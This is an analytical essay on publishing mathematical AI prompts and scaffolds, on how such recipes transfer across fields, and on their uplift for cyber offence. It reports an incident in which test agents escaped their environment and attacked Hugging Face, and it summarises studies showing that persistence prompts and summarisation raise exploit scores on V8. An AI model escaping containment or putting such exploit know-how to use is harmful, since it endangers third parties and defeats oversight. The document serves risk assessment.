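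A single success doesn't show which parts of a prompt mattered, or whether any did. Suppose 20 people each add a different phrase of encouragement to the same request, and none makes any difference. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will succeed, and that person may publish a useless phrase as a discovery. To learn what works, mathematicians need to know about the failures or compare the same model's results with and without the method. MathArena was able to make that comparison for Huang and Yang's checking loop because the code was public.

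Published methods also go out of date. As models improve, mathematicians may learn little from a short standard prompt except that they need nothing more elaborate. They would learn more from how OpenAI organised its Navier–Stokes agents, but few could afford to copy the setup.

### Settling credit

Disputes over priority are older than AI. In a comment on Woit's post, Peter Shor described a case in which someone told a researcher at another university about a problem and a general approach to it. The researcher soon posted a paper with a similar result, and there was little anyone could do to correct the record. AI runs, by contrast, can leave a dated record.

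Such a record would be useful when results appear close together. Guillen (2026) recounts in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Buckmaster announced the Euler result only a day before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The publication dates therefore reveal little about who influenced whom. Dated prompts would reveal more, though Woit recognised that priority would still be hard to settle because training data is also involved.

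Readers may need only the proof itself to see which earlier papers it draws on. After OpenAI's October release, the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique in the solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer wrote that two papers that use the technique, one co-written by Sauer, also appear in OpenAI's solutions. Sauer did not need the prompts to see this. A specialist can spot a borrowed technique in a readable proof, and the proper literature search that AGMAI requests would help non-specialists.

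Prompts are more useful for dividing credit between people and software. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, point out that "AI-discovered mathematics" covers cases as different as a model suggesting a proof, taking part in a long conversation, coordinating computations, or being one component of a larger search program. They recommend disclosing what AI did at each of four stages: posing the problem, finding the solution, verifying it and explaining it. An author could disclose much of this in a paragraph without printing the prompts, but readers would then have to trust that description.

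### Checking claims of autonomy

When a lab announces that its model solved a problem, people want to know how much help the model had. *First Proof* (2026), by the organisers of the February challenge, said it was not yet clear how well AI could solve research questions "without an expert in the loop". A lab has a commercial reason to play down the expert's role. One commenter on Woit's post suspected that OpenAI keeps its prompts private because it doesn't want to admit that people guided the model. That is a guess, but publishing the prompts would be a good way to test it.

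Outsiders can't tell how much the later prompts in the Navier–Stokes run steered the agents, because they haven't seen those prompts. Another commenter quoted Buckmaster as having been told that the model "had simply been given the problem statement". OpenAI says its staff later gave the agents further material. Both descriptions could be accurate if the first covered only the opening prompts.

Prompts are an incomplete record of human help. If a mathematician reads ten drafts and picks the best one, that choice may not appear in any prompt. The checklist in *From Solvers to Research* therefore has a separate entry for human interventions, including selection and correction.

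Outsiders can also test a system themselves instead of relying on a lab's account. The First Proof organisers didn't enforce rules or grade answers in their first round. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the second round, in which they tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds from university teams and graded the answers. Such tests are better evidence of what a system can do alone than any prompts a lab chooses to publish. But they can't establish how a lab got a particular theorem, and the organisers can only test systems they have access to.

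### Correcting for selective reporting

If a lab publishes its successes but not its failures, its model will look more reliable than it is. AGMAI's request for the number of comparable failures is meant to address this, and OpenAI largely met the request in October.

The word "comparable" gives a lab some freedom to choose which problems it counts. Suppose a model solves 40 problems out of 1,000, a success rate of 4%. If the lab decides afterwards that only 100 of them were comparable, including the 40 the model solved, it can report a rate of 40%. Readers need to know how the lab chose the problems, and preferably whether it did so before or after seeing the model's answers.

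A lab can publish these numbers without revealing its prompts, so selective reporting is only a weak argument for disclosing prompts and scaffolds, though it is a strong one for disclosing statistics. The main difficulty is trust, because outsiders can't count attempts that a lab doesn't report. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, similarly concludes that reporting standards in general are increasingly well specified, but that compliance is voluntary, uneven and largely unaudited.

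### Equal access

Hammersley, in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, worries that only a few researchers, often lab employees, have access to the best models, the tools around them and the computing power to run them. Publishing prompts and scaffolds would share the know-how and some of the tools, but not the model or the computing power.

Publication might even widen the gap between rich and poor universities. A two-page prompt for a public model helps anyone with a subscription, but a scaffold that needs thousands of agents helps only those who can pay for them. Woit treated access to the tools as a separate issue. In a social media summary, the mathematician Capucci (2026) interpreted AGMAI's advice to mean that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. The Leiden working group wants governments to invest in public computing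 infrastructure. These proposals would do more for equal access than publishing recipes would.

### A checked proof doesn't need a history

Several commenters on Woit's post argued against the proposal, or predicted how labs would resist it. One expected OpenAI to ask why it should explain anything once Lean had verified the proof. The same commenter asked whether someone who finds a counterexample to a conjecture has to explain how they found it if everyone can check it. Another pointed out that a computer-checked proof is already easier to reproduce than most mathematics.

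Woit replied, "This isn't about reproducibility." The proposal was meant to help mathematicians understand the new tools and decide how to deal with them. He thus concedes that nobody needs the prompts to check whether the theorem is true. They aren't needed even to settle another commenter's doubt, that a million lines of Lean might hide an assumption equivalent to the conclusion. AGMAI asks labs to supply a separate file stating the theorem, so that software can compare it with what the proof establishes.

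Many mathematicians want to understand a theorem as well as know that it is true. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that the purpose of academic mathematics is understanding and that answers are secondary. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) goes further and treats a proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. These views are a good reason to demand a clear explanation of the proof, but a weaker reason to demand the prompts. A mathematician trying to understand the Navier–Stokes singularity would probably learn more from a well-written paper than from the instructions given to 10,000 agents. Traces might help, because they can show which approaches failed and why.

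### Nobody asks human authors how they had the idea

Human mathematicians don't have to document how they got their ideas. One commenter imagined an author who reported thinking hard for years and then having a new idea while putting the bins out, and asked what it would mean to reproduce that. Another, Michael Bussmann, thought a human author who had met every professional standard could fairly answer that the idea had come in the shower, and asked why people should demand more of a language model.

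The comparison is misleading because the demand is directed at the people who used the model. It covers the text that a lab's staff typed and the software they wrote, not their private thoughts. Mathematicians already expect colleagues to disclose a computer calculation that a proof depends on, and under the Leiden Declaration they would also disclose their use of language models.

Human authors also explain their work outside the paper. AGMAI notes that people who make a significant advance normally give seminars and answer colleagues' questions. Bussmann agreed that mathematicians would ask a human author about the idea, though at workshops and by email rather than in the paper. When nobody at a lab can answer such questions, the record of the run is the nearest substitute. If someone can, the case for publishing the record is weaker, which may be why AGMAI asks for less in that case.

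### Nobody can rerun it

Outsiders can't test a published prompt if only the lab can use the model. One commenter thought reproducibility in the experimental sense would require public weights. Even public weights might not be enough, because models give different answers to the same prompt and OpenAI switched to a further-trained version of its model during the Navier–Stokes run. The cost, which Woit put at more than $10 million, is another obstacle.

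Bussmann compared this with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, whose results almost nobody can repeat independently. But physicists still publish descriptions of their detectors and procedures, so the comparison also supports disclosure. Cost is a problem mainly for the largest runs, and a university could probably afford to repeat many of the October results once a comparable model was on sale.

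A detailed record can partly take the place of a rerun. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) comes with a public archive of everything from one AI-assisted run, including the input, the raw output of each tool, a log of events and the scripts. Readers can follow the run step by step without repeating it. The archive also includes digital fingerprints, which would expose any later change to the files but can't show that the archive was complete to begin with.

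Some of the five benefits depend more on access to the model than others. Attempt counts are just as informative when the model is private. Most of the benefit for credit remains too, because readers can learn from a dated prompt without running it. Readers can partly check claims of autonomy by looking for hints in the prompts, but they can't confirm that the model would succeed without unrecorded help. Methods are much less useful until others have a model capable of using them, though that may take only weeks. Publication does almost nothing for equal access while the model stays private.

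### Do these documents consider misuse?

None of the mathematicians' proposals discussed here addresses the risk that a published prompt or scaffold could help an attacker. Woit did not raise it, and AGMAI's list of what to publish has no exception for dangerous material. The Harvard report lists AI safety among the aims of partnerships between universities, companies and government, but that aim is too general to settle what a lab should publish. The checklist in *From Solvers to Research* calls for exact prompts and raw records only "when lawful and practical", but that exception could cover privacy or copyright as well as security.

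The Leiden Declaration comes closest to discussing the misuse of published prompts. It warns about the use of mathematics and AI in warfare, oppression and mass surveillance, and asks mathematicians to withdraw from harmful work if necessary. It also notes that companies train general-purpose models on mathematics because they believe the resulting abilities will extend to other kinds of reasoning. But it focuses on what companies and governments do with the models, and doesn't discuss what a stranger might do with a published prompt.

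OpenAI wrote in its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, posted on 21 September, that responsible development and deployment of these abilities was "important beyond mathematics itself". That remark was about its model's abilities and does not establish that the prompts are dangerous. The mathematicians' silence doesn't establish that the prompts are safe either, since these groups were writing about credit, understanding and the future of their profession, and had little reason to study computer security.

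## Do recipes carry over from one field to another?

If a mathematics recipe helped only with mathematics, labs would have no security reason to withhold it. The evidence on transfer is mixed. Ways of organising a model's work can help in fields they weren't designed for, though often less than a recipe made for that field. Hints and checking procedures that depend on knowledge of one subject mostly don't carry over. Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of the recipes behind the labs' 2026 theorems in another field, so most of the evidence comes from other prompts and scaffolds.

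### What a sound test would look like

To test whether a recipe transfers, researchers would run a finished one unchanged in a new field. If they rewrote even one prompt for the new task, they couldn't tell how much of the result came from the original recipe. They would also keep the model and the amount of computation the same. For example, they would compare a scaffold that calls a model 20 times with 20 plain attempts, because repeated attempts help in almost any field where someone can recognise a right answer.

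They would then compare the transferred recipe with a plain prompt, to see whether it helps at all, and with a recipe made for the new field, to see how much of the possible gain it captures. If the plain prompt scores 50%, the transferred recipe 60% and the purpose-built one 70%, half of the possible gain has carried over.

Few studies do all of this. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which compares ways of organising agents to prove theorems in computer science, meets the conditions on model and computation but covers only one field. It fixes the model, the problem statement and the tools, and sets shared limits on iterations, proof attempts and rounds of discussion. An AI judge then reads the finished proof three separate times to determine whether it passes, so agents can't succeed just by satisfying their own checker.

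Each combination of model and scaffold also needs to be run several times, because a model's score varies from one run to the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of scaffolds ran each combination only once or twice. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses a better design, running every model in every scaffold several times on medical tasks. It calculates the scaffold's share of the variation in scores as (*SS*_H + *SS*_MH) / *SS*_T, where *SS*_H is the variation between scaffolds, *SS*_MH is the variation due to some scaffolds suiting some models better than others, and *SS*_T is the total variation.

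Moving a recipe to another model is different from moving it to another field. A scaffold might work in every field but only with the model its designers tuned it for. *MemoHarness* (2026) tests the two kinds of transfer separately, trying one scaffold on six outside sets of tasks and with six other models. Someone applying a recipe from a lab's announcement to another field would often need both kinds, because the lab may have used a model that nobody else has.

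### From mathematics to other subjects

An early test moved scaffolds directly out of mathematics. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had GPT-4 write agents as short programs. After each round, they measured the new agent's performance and added the agent to an archive, which GPT-4 consulted before writing the next one. They ran 30 rounds on MGSM, a set of multilingual mathematics problems, with the older GPT-3.5 solving the problems.

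Hu and colleagues then tried the three best agents on two other sets of mathematics problems and on two tests from outside mathematics. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and DROP tests reading comprehension. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for DROP, where the score measures how closely an answer matches the right one.

| Test | Step-by-step prompt | Best hand-designed agent | Three agents designed on MGSM | Agent designed for this test |
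|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (mathematics) | 28.0 | 39.0 | 47.4 to 53.4 | 53.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 34.9 | 43.6 | 64.5 to 69.5 | Not tested |
| GSM-Hard (mathematics) | 15.0 | 18.0 | 27.6 to 31.2 | Not tested |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 65.4 | 65.9 | 62.4 to 67.0 | 69.6 |
| DROP (reading) | 64.2 | 65.8 | 70.4 to 71.9 | 79.4 |

The agents did very well on new mathematics problems. On MMLU they had no clear advantage over a simple step-by-step prompt, since the margins of error were more than three points either way. On DROP, a reading test, the best transferred agent beat the step-by-step prompt by 7.7 points, about half the 15.2-point gain of an agent built for that test. Judging by their names, one of the three agents assigned roles to the model and the other two were feedback loops. Neither design is specific to mathematics, which may be why they helped with reading.

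Hu and colleagues optimised for performance without accounting for computation, so using more of it may explain part of the gains. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and a scaffold that corrected its careless mistakes might not help a current model.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, studied a much simpler technique, chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step before answering. They gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. On average, the technique added 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the remaining categories, the average score was 56.8 with the technique and 56.1 without it.

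Sprague and colleagues' own tests, on 14 models and 20 sets of questions, followed the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions in which the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. They found that the technique mainly helped models carry out calculations after they had worked out a plan, and that handing the plan to a separate solver program worked better still.

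Whether a recipe carries over may depend more on the type of reasoning than on the subject. Chain-of-thought prompting carried over from mathematics to logic puzzles, which also require a long series of exact steps, but hardly at all to common-sense questions. A mathematics recipe is more likely to work in a field that requires such steps than in one that merely seems as difficult as mathematics.

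### Newer scaffolds on unfamiliar tasks

A scaffold tuned for one set of tasks can do worse than a plain scaffold on other tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tested a scaffold that an automatic search had selected for GPT-OSS-20B, a small model with public weights, on three new labelling tasks: financial text, emotions in online comments, and bank customers' requests. The model stayed the same, and both the selected scaffold and the plain one received labelled examples from the new task.

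With one attempt per item, the tuned scaffold had a small advantage on the first two tasks, but with two attempts the plain scaffold was ahead on both. With 64 attempts, the plain scaffold was more likely on all three tasks to produce at least one right answer, by 6, 8 and 11 points. The tuned scaffold included rules that chose a prompt based on the number and length of the labels. These rules probably made the model's answers less varied, which does little harm on a first attempt but makes later attempts less useful.

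In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested more general scaffolds in an invented world with hidden laws. An agent has 200 actions to move around, read instruments and alter objects, and can make up to 18 findings about how the world works. It receives no score or hints. Li and colleagues ran five models in a simple loop that records events and lets the agent take notes, then added one of three scaffolds.

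- Self-critique periodically rewrites a summary of the agent's best explanation and of what remains puzzling.
- Falsification keeps rival explanations and favours experiments that could refute one of them.
- Evolution repeatedly alters a collection of candidate explanations and keeps those that best fit the events so far.

All three draw on methods that other researchers developed for other tasks. They added 0.23, 0.26 and 0.18 findings respectively, and the range of uncertainty around each figure includes zero. Falsification and evolution needed about twenty times as many extra model calls as self-critique, for much the same result. Falsification reduced the number of episodes in which agents ran no experiments from 18 of 39 to 5, but the additional experiments led to few additional findings.

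The gain from evolution may have been small because there was no good verifier. Similar methods have found new algorithms where software can reliably score each candidate. Here, the scaffold could only compare explanations with what the agent had already seen, and Li and colleagues had built the world so that wrong local explanations would fit much of that evidence.

Two systems running in their vendors' own scaffolds averaged more findings, with 7.6 for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and 7.1 for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, compared with 3.5 for eleven models in the simple loop. But the models differed too, and they could account for most of that advantage. In the simple loop, Claude Opus 5 averaged about 6.7 findings, though over more episodes, and Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged about 1.1. The choice of model could therefore change the average by more than five findings, while none of the three added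 scaffolds raised it by even half a finding.

### Research mathematics

The First Proof contests are informative because the organisers compared scaffolds with models working almost alone. The contests test whether one scaffold works across branches of mathematics, but not whether it carries over to other fields.

In the organisers' tests before the first round, in February 2026, the best public models proved two of the ten results. Amateurs and professional mathematicians then had a week to build scaffolds from public models. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, all these efforts together solved only one more problem. Even that gain may not be due to the scaffolds. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) points out that the organisers had run each query only once. A few more attempts without a scaffold might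 have solved the third problem too.

OpenAI and Google together solved up to eight of the problems, at least partially. Scientific American suggested that unreleased models, better internal scaffolds, or undisclosed help from mathematicians might explain this result. Google said its method involved no human intervention. Nobody can use the gap between three and eight problems to measure the value of the labs' recipes without knowing how much each factor contributed.

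Later rounds allowed a closer comparison because ProofCouncil, the scaffold from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that consults other companies' models, competed against the OpenAI model it mainly relied on (First Proof, 2026).

| Round | OpenAI's model alone | ProofCouncil |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 5 of 10 problems, $117 | 7 of 10 problems, about $3,200 |
| October 2026 | 7 of 10 problems, $36 | 9 of 10 problems, $1,888 |

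A difference of two problems is easy to overinterpret. The founding paper, *First Proof*, acknowledged that ten questions were too few to count as a benchmark. In October, ProofCouncil also cost about 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, and First Proof didn't report what Astra would have achieved with 52 attempts and a way to choose among them. The scaffold also didn't rely on Astra alone. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For these reasons, *From Solvers to Research* warns that the scores don't show how much of the difference a scaffold caused.

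Extra computation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. *First Proof Second Batch* describes attempts at a probability problem in June. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working alone for $16, based its proof on two steps that did not appear in the papers it cited. A UCLA scaffold using the same model spent $637 and relied on two very similar steps, one of which was false. ProofCouncil spent $712, found a different route, and produced mathematics that the referees considered correct and new. Two scaffolds with similar budgets can therefore get very different results from the same model, although chance may have played a part.

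A scaffold may also make results worse. In October, MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra and a second OpenAI model, solved four problems, three fewer than Astra alone. The difference could be due to the scaffold, the second model or luck.

OpenAI's October release suggests that a very simple recipe can also work across mathematics. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, and Leech and colleagues observe that the results as a whole cover most broad areas of the subject. OpenAI did not report results for the same problems with other prompts, so we can't tell from the release how much the prompt helped.

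### Moving to another model

A recipe may lose much of its value with a new model, even if the field stays the same. In *VERSE* (2026), researchers tuned ten software engineering scaffolds with a small model, then ran them unchanged with a different model. The average gain was close to zero. Fixes for errors that many models make, such as misplaced quotation marks in a typed command, carried over, but fixes for one model's peculiar habits did not.

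Other experiments had better results. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold tuned with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8% without further changes. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tuned a scaffold with Claude Opus 4.6 and then tested it on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, where it raised the score from 30.0% to 35.6%. Scaffolds from two rival tuning methods raised it only to 30.2% and 31.4%. The tuning method evidently matters, and no single figure describes how well scaffolds transfer between models.

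The same prompt can improve one model's results and worsen another's. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two structured reasoning techniques improved GPT-5-Thinking's results on a planning task but worsened those of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5-mini much more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification. A prompt that a lab wrote for an unreleased model might therefore need a lot of adjustment to work with a public one.

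### Do stronger models make recipes matter less?

General prompting techniques mostly carry over from one field to another. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) summarises earlier work by Meincke and colleagues, who found that step-by-step prompting helped older and smaller models but made a negligible difference to models trained to reason before answering, which already do what the prompt asks.

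*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found something similar in programming. Worked examples in the prompt raised the scores of GPT-3.5 and the small Mistral-7B by at least ten points on average, but they had little effect on GPT-4o or even lowered its scores. Techniques that gave GPT-4o new information still helped a little. Expert insight in a lab's prompt may therefore stay useful longer than general encouragement.

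The evidence on scaffolds is less consistent. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. On a lenient measure of success, stronger models' scores varied much less between scaffolds (the correlation between model strength and variation was −0.73). When only full credit counted, the correlation was +0.16, so stronger models were no less sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

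Studies also disagree about whether the model or the scaffold matters more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found the opposite on long programming tasks, where scores varied 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models. But the models in that experiment were close in ability, with scores no more than five points apart within any one scaffold. Researchers who compare similar models will find that scaffolds matter more, so neither ratio applies generally.

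ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models explore unfamiliar game-like environments, gives the clearest sign that scaffolds can still matter to a very strong model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. In a scaffold that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. The second scaffold let the model reuse its earlier work without adding any knowledge of the games, so the same approach should be useful in any long task.

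First Proof shows no sign that the benefit is disappearing either. ProofCouncil led OpenAI's model by two problems in both June and October, though the problems and the marking changed in between.

### Which parts travel

Repeated search is the part of a recipe that carries over most easily, because making many attempts requires no knowledge of the subject. But search in any field needs a way to verify success, and a verifier from one field usually doesn't work in another. Lean can check a formal proof in mathematics, but it can't establish that a drug is safe or a historical argument is sound.

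Checking by another model can be used in more fields than Lean, but it is less reliable. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos describe their attempt at the first round, where they believed they had solved two problems. They found that models often accepted their own faulty proofs, but that a model told to audit a proof ruthlessly could find errors even when it couldn't solve the problem itself. They had one model rewrite every step and another audit the rewritten version. The same procedure would work for a computer program or a legal argument, provided the model knew enough about the subject to recognise a mistake. The findings are three participants' impressions, with no comparison group.

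Instructions to persist are also easy to copy. The short prompt that First Proof used for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June told the model to "work very hard" and not to return until it had a complete proof. Such instructions would suit almost any task, but their exact wording may not matter much. *ReasonLab* (2026) compared prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions, from a single clause giving the model a role to a procedure for generating three worked examples. Five techniques each added about four points, and none was clearly better than the others. A technique that made the prompt longer without asking for reasoning added nothing. If the same is true of persistence, a rival who didn't know a lab's phrase could write another that worked just as well.

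Dividing work among agents carries over to problems that people can break into parts or approach from several directions, but it needs limits. When Armstrong and colleagues told a model to use as many agents as it liked, it kept launching new ones for hours until they forced it to stop. They also recommend regularly asking for the shortest version of the argument, because agents otherwise produce more text than anyone can use. That advice would help with any large project, and an outsider might not think of it before wasting a day's computation.

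Field-specific hints, such as Huang and Yang's advice to use induction or the Euler solution that OpenAI gave its agents, carry over least to other fields. Some instructions are even narrower. After a model came across a suspicious new paper, Armstrong and colleagues banned references from 2026, a rule that made sense for that contest but would rarely make sense elsewhere.

A recipe that combines search, checking, persistence and division of labour is most likely to transfer to fields where a computer can test answers quickly and cheaply, as it often can in programming. In fields where success is a matter of judgement, the same recipe may produce more attempts without making it easier to tell which one is right.

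## How much would a mathematics recipe add to cyber offence?

A mathematics recipe needs a quick way to test each attempt, and computer security often has one. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which describes a security scaffold that revises itself after failures, notes that a program can often confirm whether an attack has worked. But no published study appears to have run a scaffold built for mathematics unchanged on a security task. The available evidence is indirect, coming from scaffolds made for security or general use and from a case in which Anthropic used very general prompts to attack ciphers.

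That evidence suggests a mathematics recipe would add little for someone who already has a very capable model and a good coding agent. It could add more on long tasks that models tend to abandon, though much of that gain comes from making the model keep working.

### Proofs and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program or input that uses it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, compare the search for exploits with the search for proofs, starting from two events at OpenAI. In July 2026, during a security test with the usual safeguards off, agents running on an unreleased model escaped their test environment, and about 700 of them attacked the company Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI published its 722 mathematics manuscripts. Kang and Kim argue that the systems behind the attack and the manuscripts ran the same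 loop, in which a model proposes candidates, software checks them, and the loop keeps whatever passes.

Finding a proof and finding an exploit are logically similar tasks. Let *R*(*a*, *w*) be a test that a computer can always finish, where *a* is a problem and *w* is a candidate answer. "This theorem has a proof" and "this program has an exploit" both have the form ∃*w* *R*(*a*, *w*), meaning that some candidate passes. Logicians call this a Σ₁ statement, and one passing candidate proves it. "This program is safe" has the form ∀*w* ¬*R*(*a*, *w*), meaning that every candidate fails, which is a Π₁ statement. Failed attacks don't prove it, however many there are, because an untried one might succeed.

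Kang and Kim prove that a better source of candidates doesn't remove this difference. When a search with a limited budget finds an answer, the answer is correct, but the search will fail on infinitely many problems that have answers, however good the model is. A better recipe can only find more of the existing answers within a given budget.

A better search can give an attacker all they need, which is a single exploit. A defender can use the same search to find and fix 50 flaws and still not know whether any remain. To establish that a program is safe, the defender needs a proof, and a mathematics recipe is designed to find proofs. A recipe that works with Lean may therefore be more directly useful for verifying software than for attacking it, although Kang and Kim warn that a proof of safety moves some of the risk elsewhere.

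Their argument is about what a search can establish, not how well it performs. Two searches can have the same logical form but require quite different knowledge, so a prompt that leads a model to good proofs may still lead it to poor exploits.

### Where the comparison fails

Lean can check a finished formal proof without further ideas from the model. To check a suspected software flaw, however, an agent has to work out whether outside input can reach the faulty code, run the program, and construct an input that triggers the fault. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, measured this work in 300 runs of a single model, Qwen3.8-Flash, on open-source projects. Checking took 73.8% of the budget, and checking one suspicion used 11.1 times as much of it as forming one. On average, the agent formed 32 suspicions per run and started checking 24 of them,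 but it abandoned 63% of those checks and finished about nine.

A recipe that made the model produce more ideas would run into this bottleneck. Mathematics differs less from cyber offence here than it appears to, because an idea for a proof also takes much less work than the finished proof. GPT-6 Astra needed 17 hours to formalise the Navier–Stokes argument in Lean. Nobody has measured both fields in the same way.

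The check is also more reliable for some security flaws than for others. For memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, a standard tool detects the fault when the program runs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 112 memory errors an earlier Claude model found in the Firefox browser were real. Other flaws are harder to confirm. Galea Curmi and Wilde had models search the code of a web service and then review their own work. Depending on the model, between 5.5% and 34.5% of the security reports it kept were false or impossible to confirm. Even a real flaw may not be usable. Mythos Preview found a memory error in software that runs virtual machines, but could not build a working exploit for it.

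Mathematics also has no opponent, whereas people defending software can mislead an attacker. Zhang and colleagues added decoys to software, which are harmless code that looks vulnerable and is very hard to rule out. Across 33 projects and five models, the decoys reduced the number of real flaws that agents found by 38.7% to 60.4%. An agent warned about the decoys still found 37.2% fewer flaws than an agent given the same warning when there were no decoys. A recipe that makes a model persist could make this worse by keeping it on a decoy for longer, though Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

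Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Hephaestus* that systems built to automate science can't simply be moved into security. They point out that adversaries adapt to the methods used to study them, and that the models, tools and restrictions available to researchers change before a research project can finish. They offer an argument rather than an experiment, but neither of these conditions arises in automated theorem proving.

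Attackers usually have less information too. A mathematician can give a model the whole problem in a paragraph. Researchers who test security agents often provide the source code, a private copy of the program and as many attempts as the budget allows. Someone attacking a live network may have no code and only a few attempts before somebody notices. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared six scaffolds with human professionals in an authorised search for weaknesses in real systems. ARTEMIS, the purpose-built scaffold, ran for 16 hours, while the others, including the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code, could not work continuously for ten. Two versions of ARTEMIS with different models submitted the same number of vulnerabilities but performed quite differently. The study attributes the difference to gaps in one model's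 security knowledge, which the scaffold did not fill.

A model may also refuse offensive security work, because labs train and filter their models to decline some of it. They have no reason to block work on a theorem about prime numbers. The encouragement in Anthropic's mathematics prompts was meant to overcome doubt that a problem could be solved, and there is no reason to expect it to overcome a refusal.

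### Attacks on ciphers

Mathematics and cyber offence overlap in cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in ciphers and related methods. Cryptanalysis is largely mathematical, so a mathematics recipe would need little change to work there. Anthropic's July 2026 results on HAWK and AES are therefore the closest real case to a mathematics recipe in a dual-use field.

Anthropic's article on the results describes two set-ups. For HAWK, a researcher gave several Claude agents access to published papers and mathematical software. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised on things like keeping track of ideas. One agent rejected the central idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work. After about 60 hours, Claude had an attack that reduced the expected work needed to recover a key for the smallest version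 of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38.

On AES, Claude at first considered an improvement impossible and would not engage. After one message pointing out that models tend to do this, it rewrote its own scaffold to look for new ideas. The researcher then set a harder target, and Claude worked for three days with only three substantive prompts. It used a billion output tokens in all, and each of the two results cost about $100,000. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, calls the prompts comically plain and notes that the team was not a group of experts carefully tuning an AI.

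The AES work resembles the zeta-function run of the following month, in which Claude also began by doubting that it could make progress. The same general approach evidently works on both theorems and ciphers. It is less clear how much the encouragement contributed, because Claude changed the scaffold at the same time. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the scaffold came from its mathematics research. Claude rewrote the scaffold after one message, so if a lab withheld such a scaffold, its customers might still get it by asking the model.

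Checking was again a bottleneck. Anthropic could confirm the HAWK attack by running it from start to finish. The AES attack is far too demanding to run, so after Claude took a week to find it, two researchers spent nearly a month gaining confidence in it.

### Models that give up too early

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence on persistence. It tests two models with public weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which an agent tries to exploit known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A program awards up to 16 points per task for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Each run could last up to 2,000 turns (replies from the model).

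Without prompting to continue, the models stopped before the limit in more than 90% of runs. Kang and colleagues then had the software prompt the agent to continue whenever it stopped, and replace its history with a summary when the history grew too long. With both changes, DeepSeek's average score rose from 3.07 to 4.90 points, and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39.

A second reported measure covers the 21 tasks that Claude Mythos Preview had fully solved. It is the combined points from three runs as a percentage of the maximum.

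| Set-up on the 21 tasks | Limit per run | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo, stopping when it chose | 2,000 turns | 32.4% |
| MiMo, told to continue, with summaries | 2,000 turns | 53.3% |
| MiMo, with improved handling of summaries | 2,000 turns | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5, told to continue | 300 turns | 58.6% |

Changing the scaffold more than doubled MiMo's score without any retraining. Kang and colleagues adapted part of the scaffold, the summaries, from a method for web-search agents. This is good evidence that a general technique from another field can make a large difference in exploitation. It doesn't show that the technique would work unmodified, because they rewrote the summaries' headings to suit exploitation.

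The comparison doesn't hold computation equal either. A run that stops early uses fewer turns, so some of the gain comes from doing more work. The gains also shrank as runs went on, with DeepSeek gaining an average of 1.57 points in turns 101 to 200 but only 0.04 in turns 501 to 600. DeepSeek gained about half as much on the 20 tasks that Mythos Preview had not fully solved as on the 21 that Mythos Preview had, so persistence helped less on the harder tasks.

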